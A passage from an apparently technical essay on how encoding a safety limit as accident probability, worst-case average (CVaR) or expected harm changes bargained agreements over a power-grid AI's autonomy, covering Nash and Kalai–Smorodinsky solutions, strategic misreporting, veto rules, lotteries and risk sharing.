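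The agent benchmarks have a similar gap. IcyLake counts visits to icy tiles, all equally bad. Tangri and Calliess's main results show how often each agent exceeded the limit but not by how much, so they can't show whether agents under a probability limit shift harm into the worst cases, as Basak and Shapiro's investor does.

If the limit is on something that almost every run involves, such as energy use or wear on equipment, and staying within the limit matters more than performance, Canary looks like a good choice. A chatbot developer who worries about the worst responses has some reason to give them extra weight, and should check the result with a judge not used in training.

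Changing the formula won't supply the missing data on rare disasters. Engineers could simulate severe storms far more often than they occur and correct for this in their calculations, as researchers already do when estimating rare failures of language models. The AI would then have hundreds of blackouts to learn from instead of five, provided the engineers know which storms to simulate.

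## How the encoding changes a negotiated agreement

Before engineers train a grid controller, the company and the residents have to agree on how much it may do without human approval. In its call for proposals, ARIA suggested searching for an AI policy that implements a bargaining solution directly. Software would then compute the agreement from each side's formula for its own gains, so the residents' choice of encoding would affect the result.

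### One negotiation with three encodings

Let $x$ be the AI's level of autonomy, from 0, where it only advises human controllers, to 1, where it acts entirely on its own. The company that operates the grid gains $x$. In any year, an accident happens with probability $0.04x$ and causes harm of $100x^2$, so more autonomy makes accidents more likely and more harmful. If the talks fail, the region hires a rival whose AI has full autonomy. The operator then gets nothing, and the residents face the risks of $x=1$.

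The residents' gain from an agreement is the fall in harm compared with that deadlock. They could measure harm in three ways:

- the probability of an accident, which is $0.04x$;
- the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which is $100x^2$ if $x$ is at least 0.25, because accidents then fill the whole of the worst 1%;
- expected harm, which is $0.04x\times100x^2=4x^3$.

As a share of the harm in deadlock, these are $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. The Nash solution therefore maximizes $x(1-x^k)$, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 3. Setting the derivative to zero gives

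$$1-(k+1)x^k=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=(k+1)^{-1/k}.$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so it solves $x=1-x^k$. (When $x$ is below 0.25, the worst-1% average is $400x^3$, but neither solution falls in that range.)

| The residents count | Nash agreement | Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement | Accident probability under Nash | Severity under Nash | Expected harm under Nash |
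|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 25 | 0.50 |
| Worst-1% average | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.3% | 33 | 0.77 |
| Expected harm | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2.5% | 40 | 1.00 |

Residents who count only the probability of an accident get the least autonomous system. It has half the autonomy of the system that residents get when they count expected harm, though I would have guessed the opposite order.

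The order doesn't depend on multiplying the gains, as Nash does. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, prefers to scale each side's gain so that deadlock counts as 0 and its best agreement as 1, and then to maximize the sum. This gives an autonomy level of 0.50 for the worst-1% average and 0.58 for expected harm. For probability, the sum is the same at every level of autonomy, so the rule doesn't single out a level.

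### Why counting severity protects the residents less

Cutting autonomy from 1 to 0.5 reduces the accident probability by half, the worst-1% average by three quarters and expected harm by seven eighths. Residents who judge safety by expected harm therefore gain little from pushing for autonomy below 0.5, while the operator still loses as much from each further cut as from the one before.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, so a small change there raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At $x=0.5$, raising autonomy by 0.01 adds 2% to the operator's gain and lowers the gain of residents who count probability by 2%, so 0.5 is the agreement with those residents. The same change lowers the gain of residents who count expected harm by only about 0.9%, so with them the product keeps rising until autonomy reaches 0.63. *Nash bargaining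 and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) gives a general test: if one bargainer replaces another, the newcomer gets a better deal exactly when a small change at the old agreement would alter the newcomer's gain by a larger percentage than the predecessor's.

The same mathematics underlies a 1981 theorem by Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler, which shows that when the agreements themselves involve no risk, a more risk-averse bargainer gets a worse deal under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In expected utility theory, a person is risk-averse if each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. For residents who count expected harm, each further cut in autonomy brings a smaller gain than the last, so they bargain as a risk-averse person would, whatever they feel about gambling.

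Rausser and Simon argue that the theorem is fragile. Under the Nash solution, it depends on how a bargainer values outcomes worse than the agreement, not better ones. On the grid, the residents' view of accidents at autonomy levels between 0.5 and 1 weakens their position. A change in their view of the small accidents at 0.2 would not move the Nash agreement.

CVaR weakens the residents' position here because of how accidents change with autonomy, but it doesn't make people weak bargainers in general. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) studies people who reweight probabilities but value each certain pound equally, as CVaR does. When two such risk-averse people divide a sum of money, the Nash solution splits it equally, however risk-averse either of them is. The next table gives the Nash agreements for different ways that accidents could change with autonomy,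 assuming that full autonomy still brings a 4% chance of losing 100 and that the parties can't agree on a lottery.

| As autonomy rises | Probability | Worst-1% average | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents become likelier and worse | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Accidents only become likelier | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Accidents only become worse | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the second row, every accident causes harm of 100. The worst-1% average stays at 100 until the probability of an accident drops below 1%, so residents who judge safety by this average gain nothing until autonomy is below 0.25, and they get the best protection in the table. In the third row, the probability of an accident is always 4%. Residents who judge safety by this probability gain nothing from any agreement, and the operator gets full autonomy.

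When safety is measured as the probability of a violation, the agreement also depends on how much harm counts as a violation. If only accidents with harm above 50 count, no accident is severe enough until autonomy passes 0.71, so the Nash agreement in the original example rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

### Ten times the harm, the same agreement

The worst-1% average in deadlock is 100 and the expected harm is only 4, but neither solution depends on units, so only the curvature affects the agreement.

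But Volij and Winter point out that a change in the facts can cancel out in the same way. In their example, two people bargain over 50 poker chips worth one cent each. If the chips become worth two cents to one of them, the division of the chips stays the same.

If every accident on the grid became ten times as severe, including those under the rival company, the bargaining solution would still set autonomy at 0.63 for residents who count expected harm. Putting a price on harm would make autonomy depend on severity. If the operator had to pay 0.25 per unit of expected harm, it would maximize $x-0.25\times4x^3$ and choose 0.58. With accidents ten times as severe, it would choose 0.18. Residents who want the size of the danger to affect the level of autonomy, and not just how the gains from avoiding it are divided, need something more than a bargaining solution.

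### A limit as a veto and as a score

Suppose the residents instead insist that the probability of an accident be at most 1% a year. This requires $0.04x\le0.01$, so autonomy $x$ can be at most 0.25.

If the limit is a veto, it removes every agreement above 0.25 before bargaining starts. The Nash product increases up to 0.25 under all three encodings, so the Nash solution is 0.25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be lower because the veto also reduces the operator's maximum gain to 0.25. If the residents still judge agreements within the limit by probability, the solution satisfies $x/0.25=1-x$, which gives 0.20.

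Choo and colleagues similarly treat each stakeholder's threshold as a condition for taking part. They deliberately leave out whether people state their thresholds honestly, which matters a lot here. If the operator refused to go below 0.5, the residents would be better off accepting than letting the rival take over. Their veto works only if the operator believes they would choose deadlock anyway, or if someone else enforces it.

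A law could enforce it but would probably bind the rival as well. Deadlock would then mean autonomy of 0.25 instead of 1, which strengthens the residents' position. The Nash agreement falls to 0.125 if the residents count the probability of an accident, and to 0.16 if they count either expected harm or the worst-1% average. Those two measures give the same result because accidents are now rare enough that the worst-1% average is proportional to expected harm.

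The residents could also score an agreement 1 if it meets the limit and 0 if it doesn't. Agreements above 0.25 are then still possible, but the residents gain nothing from them. The Nash product is $x$ up to 0.25 and zero above it, so without lotteries the agreement is again 0.25. All of the residents' gain comes at the end of the negotiation instead of the beginning, which makes them bargain hard.

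The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution works badly with such a score because no agreement gives both sides the same fraction of their largest gain. At 0.25 the residents get 100% of theirs and the operator gets 25%. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys versions of both solutions for cases like this, where lotteries are unavailable. Its version of Kalai–Smorodinsky lets the parties throw gains away, so it would give each side 25%. The operator could satisfy the residents completely without giving up any of its own gain, but the rule doesn't require it to.

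Both the veto and the yes-or-no score can fail if the limit is unattainable. Suppose the AI can't run the grid with autonomy below 0.3. Residents with a veto end up in deadlock and face the rival's fully autonomous system. Residents with a yes-or-no score gain nothing from any agreement, so the operator gets full autonomy. Residents who simply counted probability would still have limited autonomy to 0.50.

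### When deadlock is worse, or merely certain

Now suppose the rival's system is much more dangerous than the operator's. An accident still has a 4% probability, but its severity is 1,000. Residents who count probability see no difference and still get 0.50. For residents who count expected harm, the Nash product is proportional to

$$x(10-x^3),$$

which rises all the way to $x=1$. They concede full autonomy, because even that removes nine tenths of the harm they would otherwise face. Residents who count the worst-1% average do the same. A severity of 1,000 isn't even necessary, since they concede everything once the rival's accidents reach a severity of 300, and residents who count expected harm do so at 400. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a little kinder and gives 0.92 in both cases when the severity is 1,000.

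An operator who knows that the residents count severity therefore has a reason to make the alternative look terrible. Counting only probability protects the residents from this tactic, but it also means ignoring how severe the alternative could be, even if the danger is real.

Deadlock could also mean keeping the old control system, which has many small outages. Suppose it loses exactly 4 every year. Its expected harm equals that of full autonomy, but its loss is certain. The table compares the Nash agreements and adds expected squared harm, which represents residents who are risk-averse in the usual expected-utility sense.

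| The residents count | Rival with severity 100 | Rival with severity 1,000 | Certain loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-1% average | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Expected harm | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Expected squared harm | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

When the loss in deadlock is certain, giving extra weight to severe accidents helps the residents. At autonomy of 0.63 they would lose 40 in an accident, ten times what they lose under the old system, so the operator has to offer them much more before they accept that gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982) identified this effect in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. When an agreement might leave a player worse off than deadlock would, a more risk-averse player may need better terms to agree. In the first column, deadlock carries the same kind of gamble as the agreements,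 but larger, so the residents have no safe alternative to hold out for.

The probability measure does worst when the alternative is a guaranteed loss. The old system causes some loss every year, so by this measure any agreement looks like a large improvement, and the residents accept full autonomy. If only losses above 5 counted as violations, the old system would have none, and the residents would accept no autonomy level above 0.22.

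For most power grids, deadlock seems more likely to leave the old system in place than to let a reckless rival build a new one. In that case, the residents have good reason to count the severity of harm. A frontier AI developer might argue that a less careful competitor will build the system if it doesn't, which is closer to the first two columns.

### Choosing an encoding for advantage

If the encoding affects the agreement, each side has a reason to choose the encoding that gets it better terms. Suppose the residents really care about expected harm, and a rival with full autonomy is waiting. If they say so, the agreement sets autonomy at 0.63 and expected harm is 1. If they instead claim to care only about the probability of an accident, autonomy drops to 0.50 and expected harm to 0.5.

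*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes older results on this kind of pretence. Suppose everyone knows how each party ranks the possible agreements but not how strongly it feels about each step. Under the Nash solution, each party then does best to declare gains as close to a straight line as its ranking allows, whatever the other side does. Parties dividing a single good end up with equal shares. Here, everyone knows that the residents want less autonomy and the operator wants more, so both would declare straight lines and agree on 0.50. The operator has the same temptation as the residents. If it really earned most of its profit from the first steps of automation, so that its gain were $\sqrt{x}$, it would get less autonomy by declaring that gain than by declaring a straight line.

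These results assume that nobody can claim to gain more from each step than from the one before. The yes-or-no score violates this assumption, and without lotteries it encourages ultimatums. Residents get 0.05 if they claim that nothing higher is acceptable. But the operator can claim that nothing below 0.9 is worth having, and if both do this, the talks fail and the residents get the rival.

Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, analyse a case in which the parties choose risk measures much like the residents'. An insurer wants to pay a reinsurer to take on a risky portfolio. Each party states a risk measure that combines, with chosen weights, the expected loss and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. A version of the Nash bargaining solution that favours the stronger party then sets the terms.

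In one example, the insurer's true weight on the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is two thirds, and the reinsurer's is one third. The reinsurer has four fifths of the bargaining power. The deal produces a total gain of about 1.54, and if both are honest, the insurer gets 0.31 and the reinsurer 1.23. If only the insurer lies, claiming a weight of one third, it looks no more worried than the reinsurer and gets the whole 1.54. The reinsurer gets it all if the insurer is honest and the reinsurer claims two thirds. In every equilibrium that benefits both sides, they state the same weight, somewhere between their true ones, and the original bargaining power no longer matters.

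The pretence doesn't reduce the total gain in that example, because the premium can move money between the two sides while the portfolio changes hands as before. The autonomy negotiation has no such payment between the company and the residents, so a false encoding there changes the level of autonomy and therefore the chance of an accident.

Strategic claims can have milder effects when the parties negotiate over several things. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two people who divide several goods and can misstate their preferences entirely. One equilibrium is the division they would reach by trading honestly from equal incomes. Kıbrıs extends this to shared goods that both sides pay for, which are closer to safety on a power grid. Some equilibria match what people would choose if each paid a personal price for the shared good, but others can be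 wasteful.

Appearing relaxed about risk isn't always the best tactic either. In a model by the economist Martin Osborne, where bargainers are unsure about each other and each waits for the other to give in, a party may want to look more risk-averse than it is. So whether a party should claim to count probability depends on the bargaining procedure and on what would happen in a deadlock. A simple precaution would be to fix the encoding before anyone knows which systems are on offer, and to ask the residents for evidence, such as their answers on whether one large accident is worse than several small ones.

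### Asking for a utility and a threshold

A bargaining solution depends on how much each side gains, while a veto depends on what each side refuses. Dong and colleagues use both kinds of information in their model of collective consent. Each voter assigns a utility to every option, sets a threshold, and approves the options whose utility reaches it. The result is a set of permitted options, from which someone else chooses later.

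Under the proportional veto rule, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that enough other options are better. A group with 60% of the voters needs to prefer more than 40% of the options to the one it wants to block, and a group with 40% needs to prefer more than 60%.

Suppose that 60 of 100 voters fear accidents and approve only of autonomy up to 0.25. The other 40 want cheaper electricity and approve only of autonomy of at least 0.2. The first group can block everything above 0.4, and the second can block everything below 0.2, so the permitted range is 0.2 to 0.4. Most of that range lacks majority approval, so Dong and colleagues also propose an *approval-weighted* version, which compares the size of a blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option instead of with the whole electorate. The 60 voters can then block everything above 0.25,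 which leaves only the range that everyone approves of.

The company and the residents could then bargain within the permitted range. If that range is 0.2 to 0.4, the Nash agreement is 0.4 under all three of the original encodings, because each would lead to more autonomy without the upper limit. If the range were 0.2 to 0.6, the agreement would again depend on the encoding, with values of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60.

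These rules use utilities only to rank options, so curvature has no effect on which options they permit. Residents who count probability and residents who count expected harm both prefer less autonomy, so they would block the same levels if their thresholds were the same. Residents therefore gain nothing by pretending to count probability. The encoding can still matter, because the three encodings rank systems A, B and C differently. The scale for the options matters too. If the designers measured autonomy by $x^2$ instead of $x$, the proportional rule would let the 60 voters block only levels above 0.63.

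People can still misstate their thresholds. If the 60 voters claimed to approve of autonomy only up to 0.1, the proportional rule would permit the same range as before, but the approval-weighted rule would permit nothing. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave incentives to future work.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. One, CoVal, has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority rule permitted an answer that a cohesive group should have been able to block. The proportional veto rule never did this, but in 52 cases it permitted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved of. The approval-weighted rule permitted neither kind of answer in any dataset, as its definition guarantees. However, it often permitted answers that some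 people rejected when another answer had everyone's approval, so they add a filter to remove those.

None of the five datasets involves choosing between formulas for the same harm. A useful experiment would give people the same facts about a power grid and ask each for a threshold and a ranking. It would vary only whether they see the probability of an accident, the expected harm, or the average harm in the worst 1% of outcomes. If their thresholds corresponded to about the same level of autonomy under all three measures, the choice of encoding would matter much less for consent than it does for bargaining.

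## Lotteries, the risk of deadlock and shared losses

The company and the residents could agree to let chance choose the system, for example by tossing a coin between a cautious one and a bold one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions normally assume that parties can do this, and that each party values a lottery at the average of its possible results. The set of possible payoffs is then convex, because a lottery between two agreements can produce any payoff pair on the straight line between them. Valuing lotteries this way suits residents who measure safety by the probability of harm or by expected harm, since both are averages over all outcomes, but not residents who use the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR).

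### A coin toss between two systems

Suppose one system has a 2% chance each year of losing 100 and another is harmless. The parties could toss a coin to decide which one runs the whole region, or they could let each run half, so that a failure of the risky one loses only 50.

| | Probability of a loss above 5 | Expected harm | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky system everywhere | 2% | 2 | 100 |
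| Coin toss | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Half the region each | 2% | 1 | 50 |

The coin toss halves the probability and the expected harm. It leaves the worst-1% average at 100, because a 1% chance of losing 100 still makes up all of the worst 1% of outcomes. Residents with a chance constraint should therefore prefer the coin toss, while those with a CVaR limit should prefer to divide the region. Residents who count expected harm have no reason to prefer either option.

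Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain that dividing a portfolio can reduce risk, whereas a lottery adds a source of risk, the toss itself. They study a broad class of measures, including CVaR, that reward diversification. Under some technical conditions, expected harm is the only measure in the class for which a lottery never scores worse than the average of its parts.

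*On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) proves that a lottery between two systems never has a better CVaR than the average of the two systems' CVaRs. This follows from the reserve formula. For any fixed reserve, the lottery's expected cost is the average of the two systems' expected costs. But a company facing a coin toss has to choose one reserve for both systems, whereas it could choose the best reserve for each if it knew which would run.

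A lottery between two systems can therefore break a CVaR limit that each system meets on its own, as when the earlier coin toss raised the worst-5% average from 2 to 2.8. This can't happen with a chance constraint, because if each system has at most a 1% chance of a violation, so does any lottery between them.

### Lotteries that every stakeholder accepts

Choo and colleagues use lotteries to find a deployment that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. In their example, three stakeholders each have a score for each of three options and a minimum that their average score must reach. The last column gives the average score of a lottery that picks the first option with probability 25%, the second with 60% and the third with 15%.

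| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Bar | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second stakeholder | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third stakeholder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

At least one stakeholder rejects each option on its own, but all three accept the lottery.

The algorithm that searches for such a lottery isn't given the scores or the bars. It can only propose a lottery to a stakeholder, who answers yes or no. To learn one stakeholder's standard, it first proposes each option separately. It then mixes an option the stakeholder rejects with one they accept, and varies the probabilities to find the point where the answer changes. With $m$ options, at most $m-1$ such points determine the stakeholder's answer to every possible lottery, because an average score changes linearly with the probabilities.

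The algorithm doesn't need to learn everyone's standard. It proposes a lottery that satisfies the standards it has learned so far, and studies another stakeholder only if that stakeholder says no. With $n$ stakeholders and scores in steps of $s$, the number of questions is at most of the order of

$$n^2+nm\log(1/s).$$

A randomized version needs fewer questions on average when there are far more stakeholders than options. Choo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions needed by any algorithm that is always right grows in proportion to $n$ when there are many stakeholders, and with the logarithm of the precision. If no acceptable lottery exists, the algorithm detects this, which tells the developers that they need better options. They could instead settle for the lottery that the most stakeholders accept, but finding it is NP-hard, even when all the scores are known.

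A chance constraint fits this model. The score is the probability of avoiding a violation, and a 1% limit on violations becomes a threshold of 99%. Expected harm fits if harm has a known maximum, which is needed to scale the scores to between 0 and 1. CVaR doesn't fit. A resident with a cap of 2 on the worst-5% average would accept both systems in the coin-toss example. The algorithm would then wrongly infer, without further questions, that she accepts any lottery between them. She could avoid this by fixing the reserve in the CVaR formula beforehand, because the formula's value for a lottery would then be the probability-weighted average of its values for the two systems. Any lottery she accepted would meet her cap, but she might reject some that meet it.

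How often the draw takes place also matters. If the parties draw once and then run the chosen option for years, at least one stakeholder in the example is left with an option below their bar and may want to withdraw their consent. Choo and colleagues suggest a different kind of mixture, which sends 90% of traffic to a high-performance but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Over a year, that is closer to dividing the region than to tossing a coin. Residents who care about the worst years should therefore ask for the distribution of total annual harm under the routing rule, which differs from a lottery between the two models' annual harms.

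### How a strict limit can end in a gamble

In the autonomy example, the operator gains $x$ from autonomy level $x$, and the annual chance of an accident is $0.04x$. When the residents gave an agreement a score of 1 for keeping that chance within a 1% limit and 0 for exceeding the limit, the Nash agreement without lotteries was an autonomy level of 0.25.

With lotteries, the operator can propose autonomy of 0.25 with probability $q$ and full autonomy otherwise. The residents' average score is $q$ and the operator's average gain is $0.25q+(1-q)$, so the Nash product is

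$$q\,(1-0.75q).$$

This is largest at $q=2/3$. The agreement is therefore a one-in-three chance of full autonomy, and the overall accident probability is

$$\tfrac23\times1\%+\tfrac13\times4\%=2\%.$$

The residents asked for an accident probability of at most 1%, but the agreement gives them 2%. Their expected harm is 1.375, compared with 0.50 for residents who counted only the accident probability and settled on autonomy of 0.50. Their average harm in the worst 1% of cases is 100, the same as in deadlock. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives each side four sevenths of its largest gain, with an even higher accident probability of about 2.3%.

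The cause is the yes-or-no score, because averaging it treats a two-thirds chance of meeting the requirement as two thirds of a success. Residents who applied their 1% limit to the whole lottery, including the draw, would reject this agreement. They should say beforehand whether the limit applies to the whole lottery or to each possible result of the draw separately.

Peitler has a more basic objection to such lotteries. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select a coin toss over giving the item directly to either person. But an arbitrator who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms values the toss at the average of its two results, which can't be higher than both. The same objection applies on the grid, where the Nash product is 1/3 for the lottery, 1/4 for autonomy of 0.25 and 0 for full autonomy.

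Peitler would instead add up the scaled gains, which total 1.25 at an autonomy of 0.25 and 1 at full autonomy, so the residents would get the safe system for certain.

One reply is that a coin toss is fair. Peitler accepts that people may value a public toss for its own sake, and that a toss can break a tie or restrain a biased arbitrator, but argues that none of this justifies a strict preference for choosing between outcomes by a secret lottery. Peitler's objection seems strong against software that computes an agreement on everyone's behalf, since such software acts as an arbitrator, but it is weaker against two parties who negotiate for themselves. The operator prefers the lottery to autonomy of 0.25, the residents prefer it to full autonomy, and the two together need not behave like one rational person.

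### Threatening deadlock

Lotteries matter even when neither side wants one, because holding out for better terms risks deadlock. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) uses this risk to define the Nash solution without multiplying any gains. One side *objects* to a proposal if it would rather insist on something better, at a stated risk of deadlock, than accept. The other side can *counter* if it would rather insist on the original proposal, at the same risk, than give in. An agreement is a solution if each side can counter every objection by the other.

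For example, suppose the residents measure harm by the probability of an accident, so that their gain is proportional to $1-x$, and the proposal is autonomy of 0.4. The operator would accept an 18% risk of deadlock to get 0.5, because $0.82\times0.5=0.41$ is more than 0.4. The residents wouldn't accept that risk to keep autonomy at 0.4, because $0.82\times0.6=0.492$ is less than the 0.5 they would get by giving in. So 0.4 isn't a solution. At 0.5, each side can counter any objection from the other, and this agreement also maximizes the product of their gains. The two definitions always give the same agreement when both sides average over outcomes.

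The advantage of this definition is that it also applies to parties who don't average. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, derive a formula for parties who multiply the gain $u_i(x)$ from an agreement by a weight $w_i(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agreement goes through. The solution maximizes

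$$u_1(x)^{w_2'(1)}\;u_2(x)^{w_1'(1)}.$$

The slope $w_i'(1)$ measures how quickly party $i$'s valuation falls when a small risk of deadlock appears. The slope is 1 for a party who averages over outcomes. Each party's slope is the exponent on the other's gain, so a party who is more sensitive to small risks strengthens the opponent.

Residents who judge the risk of deadlock by the worst-1% average are extremely sensitive. A 0.5% risk of deadlock fills half of their worst 1% and wipes out half of their gain, and a 1% risk wipes out all of it. Their slope is 100. If the operator averages, the solution maximizes

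$$x^{100}(1-x^2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\sqrt{100/102}\approx0.99.$$

These residents got autonomy of 0.58 earlier, but now they concede almost everything because the operator can threaten them with a risk that barely matters to it.

This calculation stretches the formula in two ways. First, Houba and colleagues assume that the weight always rises with $p$, but here it is zero until $p$ reaches 99%. The result still holds, because autonomy of 0.99 passes the test of objections and counters. Second, and more importantly, the calculation treats each system's worst-1% average as a certain harm, as if deadlock meant losing 100 for sure. The rival causes an accident in only 4% of years, so a 1% risk of deadlock adds a 0.04% chance of losing 100. If the residents judge the whole gamble at once, their slope is 4 and the agreement is 0.82. The Kalai–Smorodinsky version that Houba and colleagues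 use gives similar results, with 0.99 if the averages are treated as certain harms and 0.83 if the residents judge the whole gamble, compared with 0.62 before.

Now suppose the residents ignore any risk of deadlock up to 1%, as someone who judges it by value-at-risk would. They can then object to any proposal above zero autonomy by insisting on slightly less at a 1% risk. The operator can't counter, because it wouldn't run a 1% risk to save less than 1% of its gain. This rules out every level of autonomy above zero. Zero fails too, so no agreement passes the test. At zero the operator has nothing to lose, so it can object by demanding more autonomy at a large risk, which the residents don't ignore.

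Real negotiations also might not end at these solutions. When both sides average over outcomes, the Nash solution is closely linked to a process in which the parties take turns making offers, with a small risk of breakdown after each refusal. Houba and colleagues doubt that this link extends to parties who weight probabilities, because such parties' preferences between two offers can change between rounds.

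### When fear of bad luck helps

In those examples, caution about small risks hurts the residents because the operator can use deadlock as a threat. The same caution can help them when the agreement itself is a lottery. Suppose only two systems are available, one with full autonomy and one that is harmless but earns the operator nothing. The parties negotiate over the probability $q$ of getting the harmless system, and deadlock still means full autonomy under the rival.

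If the residents judge systems by accident probability or expected harm, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both set $q$, the probability of getting the harmless system, at 50%. If they judge by the worst-1% average, a lottery doesn't benefit them until $q$ passes 75%, because the chance of losing 100 is at least 1% until then. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then sets $q$ at 80%, and the Nash solution sets it at 87.5%.

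Köbberling and Peters (2003), in *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, find this kind of contrast more generally. People can be risk-averse because they value each extra unit of gain less than the one before, or because they give extra weight to the probabilities of bad outcomes, as CVaR does. In a large class of problems, the first kind helps a person's opponent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while the second hurts the opponent. They find no such regular pattern under the Nash solution.

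Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, reach similar results for agreements that depend on future events, such as a wage tied to the state of the economy. They note that their results conflict with what Rubinstein and colleagues found for the Nash solution, where greater risk aversion is a disadvantage. This may be partly because the lotteries are terms of the agreement in one case and threats in the other. It would be unwise to tell residents that CVaR makes them strong or weak bargainers without first checking which role the lotteries play.

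One way to avoid these problems is to leave out the parties' attitudes to lotteries. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, imagine a mediator who makes a single proposal and wants both sides to accept it. If the mediator believes that their decisions are independent, the best proposal maximizes the product of the two probabilities of acceptance. This rule has the same form as the Nash solution but requires neither lotteries nor a convex set of payoffs.

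For the grid, the mediator would need to estimate how likely the residents are to accept each level of autonomy. Suppose the operator accepts autonomy $x$ with probability $x$. If the residents' highest acceptable level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they accept $x$ with probability $1-x$ and the best proposal is 0.50. If instead their highest acceptable worst-1% average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best proposal is 0.58. The encoding still matters, but only through the residents' probability of accepting each level, which the mediator could study with a survey.

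### Sharing a project when each side fears the worst

Payments between the parties are another way to avoid the trouble with lotteries. If one party pays another £1 for certain, the payer's CVaR rises by exactly £1 and the recipient's falls by the same amount. With such payments, the possible payoffs form a straight line, so the parties don't need lotteries to fill gaps.

Gutjahr, Kovacevic and Wozabal, in *Risk-Averse Bargaining in a Stochastic Optimization Context*, develop a bargaining solution for this case. Several parties run a project together and agree in advance how to divide its uncertain profit. Each judges its share by a coherent measure, such as CVaR, restated so that higher is better. Let $v_i$ be the value to party $i$ of what it would have without the project, and $z$ the largest total value that the parties can create by managing the project and dividing its profit as well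 as possible. The solution gives party $i$ a value of

$$u_i=\frac{v_i}{v_1+\dots+v_n}\,z.$$

This follows from three requirements. The agreement must be efficient, it must treat identical parties alike, and no party may gain by posing as several smaller ones. The last requirement replaces one of Nash's and makes the shares proportional to what each party gives up.

In the paper's example, a couple and a family own a house near Munich together. They consider spending €9,750 on solar panels, but each household could invest its share in German stocks instead. Each household judges an uncertain profit by a mixture of its overall average and its average over the worst outcomes, which are the worst 10% for the couple and the worst 5% for the family. Gutjahr and colleagues chose these preferences for illustration.

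Without the panels, the stocks are worth 6,030 to the couple and 5,150 to the family. With the panels, the couple gets 16,145 and the family 13,788, about 2.7 times what each started with. The ordinary Nash solution would divide the increase equally, leaving the couple with about 740 less. The contract gives the couple a fairly steady, capped return, while the family takes on most of the risk of a bad result and most of the benefit of a good one.

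The households also have to choose the direction of the panels. Panels facing 4 degrees west of south would produce the most electricity, but 18 degrees east of south is best for the households because they can then use more of the electricity themselves. Using a kilowatt-hour saves them about 30 cents, while selling it earns only 10. They have no reason to argue about the direction, because whatever raises the total $z$ raises both shares in proportion. They can therefore choose the direction first and divide the money afterwards.

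If the grid company could compensate the residents for harm, both might want the level of autonomy with the highest total value. But the formula wouldn't apply directly, because it assumes that everyone's alternative has positive value, and the residents' alternative is a dangerous rival. Some residents may also refuse to put a price on a blackout at a hospital.

Risk aversion can even give such parties a reason to cooperate. Two households that pool their uncertain incomes gain nothing on average, but the worst case may be less severe for each. In Gutjahr and colleagues' solution, everyone's share rises and falls with how well the project does.

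### How three parties can hide a catastrophe

The opposite happens when the parties judge their shares by value-at-risk. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a grid failure that costs 300. The cause is equally likely to be a software fault, an operating error or an equipment failure, and no two of these happen in the same year. The AI's developer, the grid company and the equipment maker sign a contract under which each pays for the failures it causes.

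Each party now has a 1% chance of losing 300. Its value-at-risk at 1% is zero, so all three report no risk. The table compares this contract with two other ways of dividing the loss and gives the total risk the three parties report under each.

| Who pays | Total value-at-risk at 1% | Total worst-1% average | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party pays everything | 300 | 300 | 9 |
| Each party pays a third | 300 | 300 | 9 |
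| Each party pays for its own failures | 0 | 900 | 9 |

Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove the general rule. If party $i$ ignores events with probability up to $\alpha_i$, the lowest total that the parties can report by dividing a loss $L$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n}(L).$$

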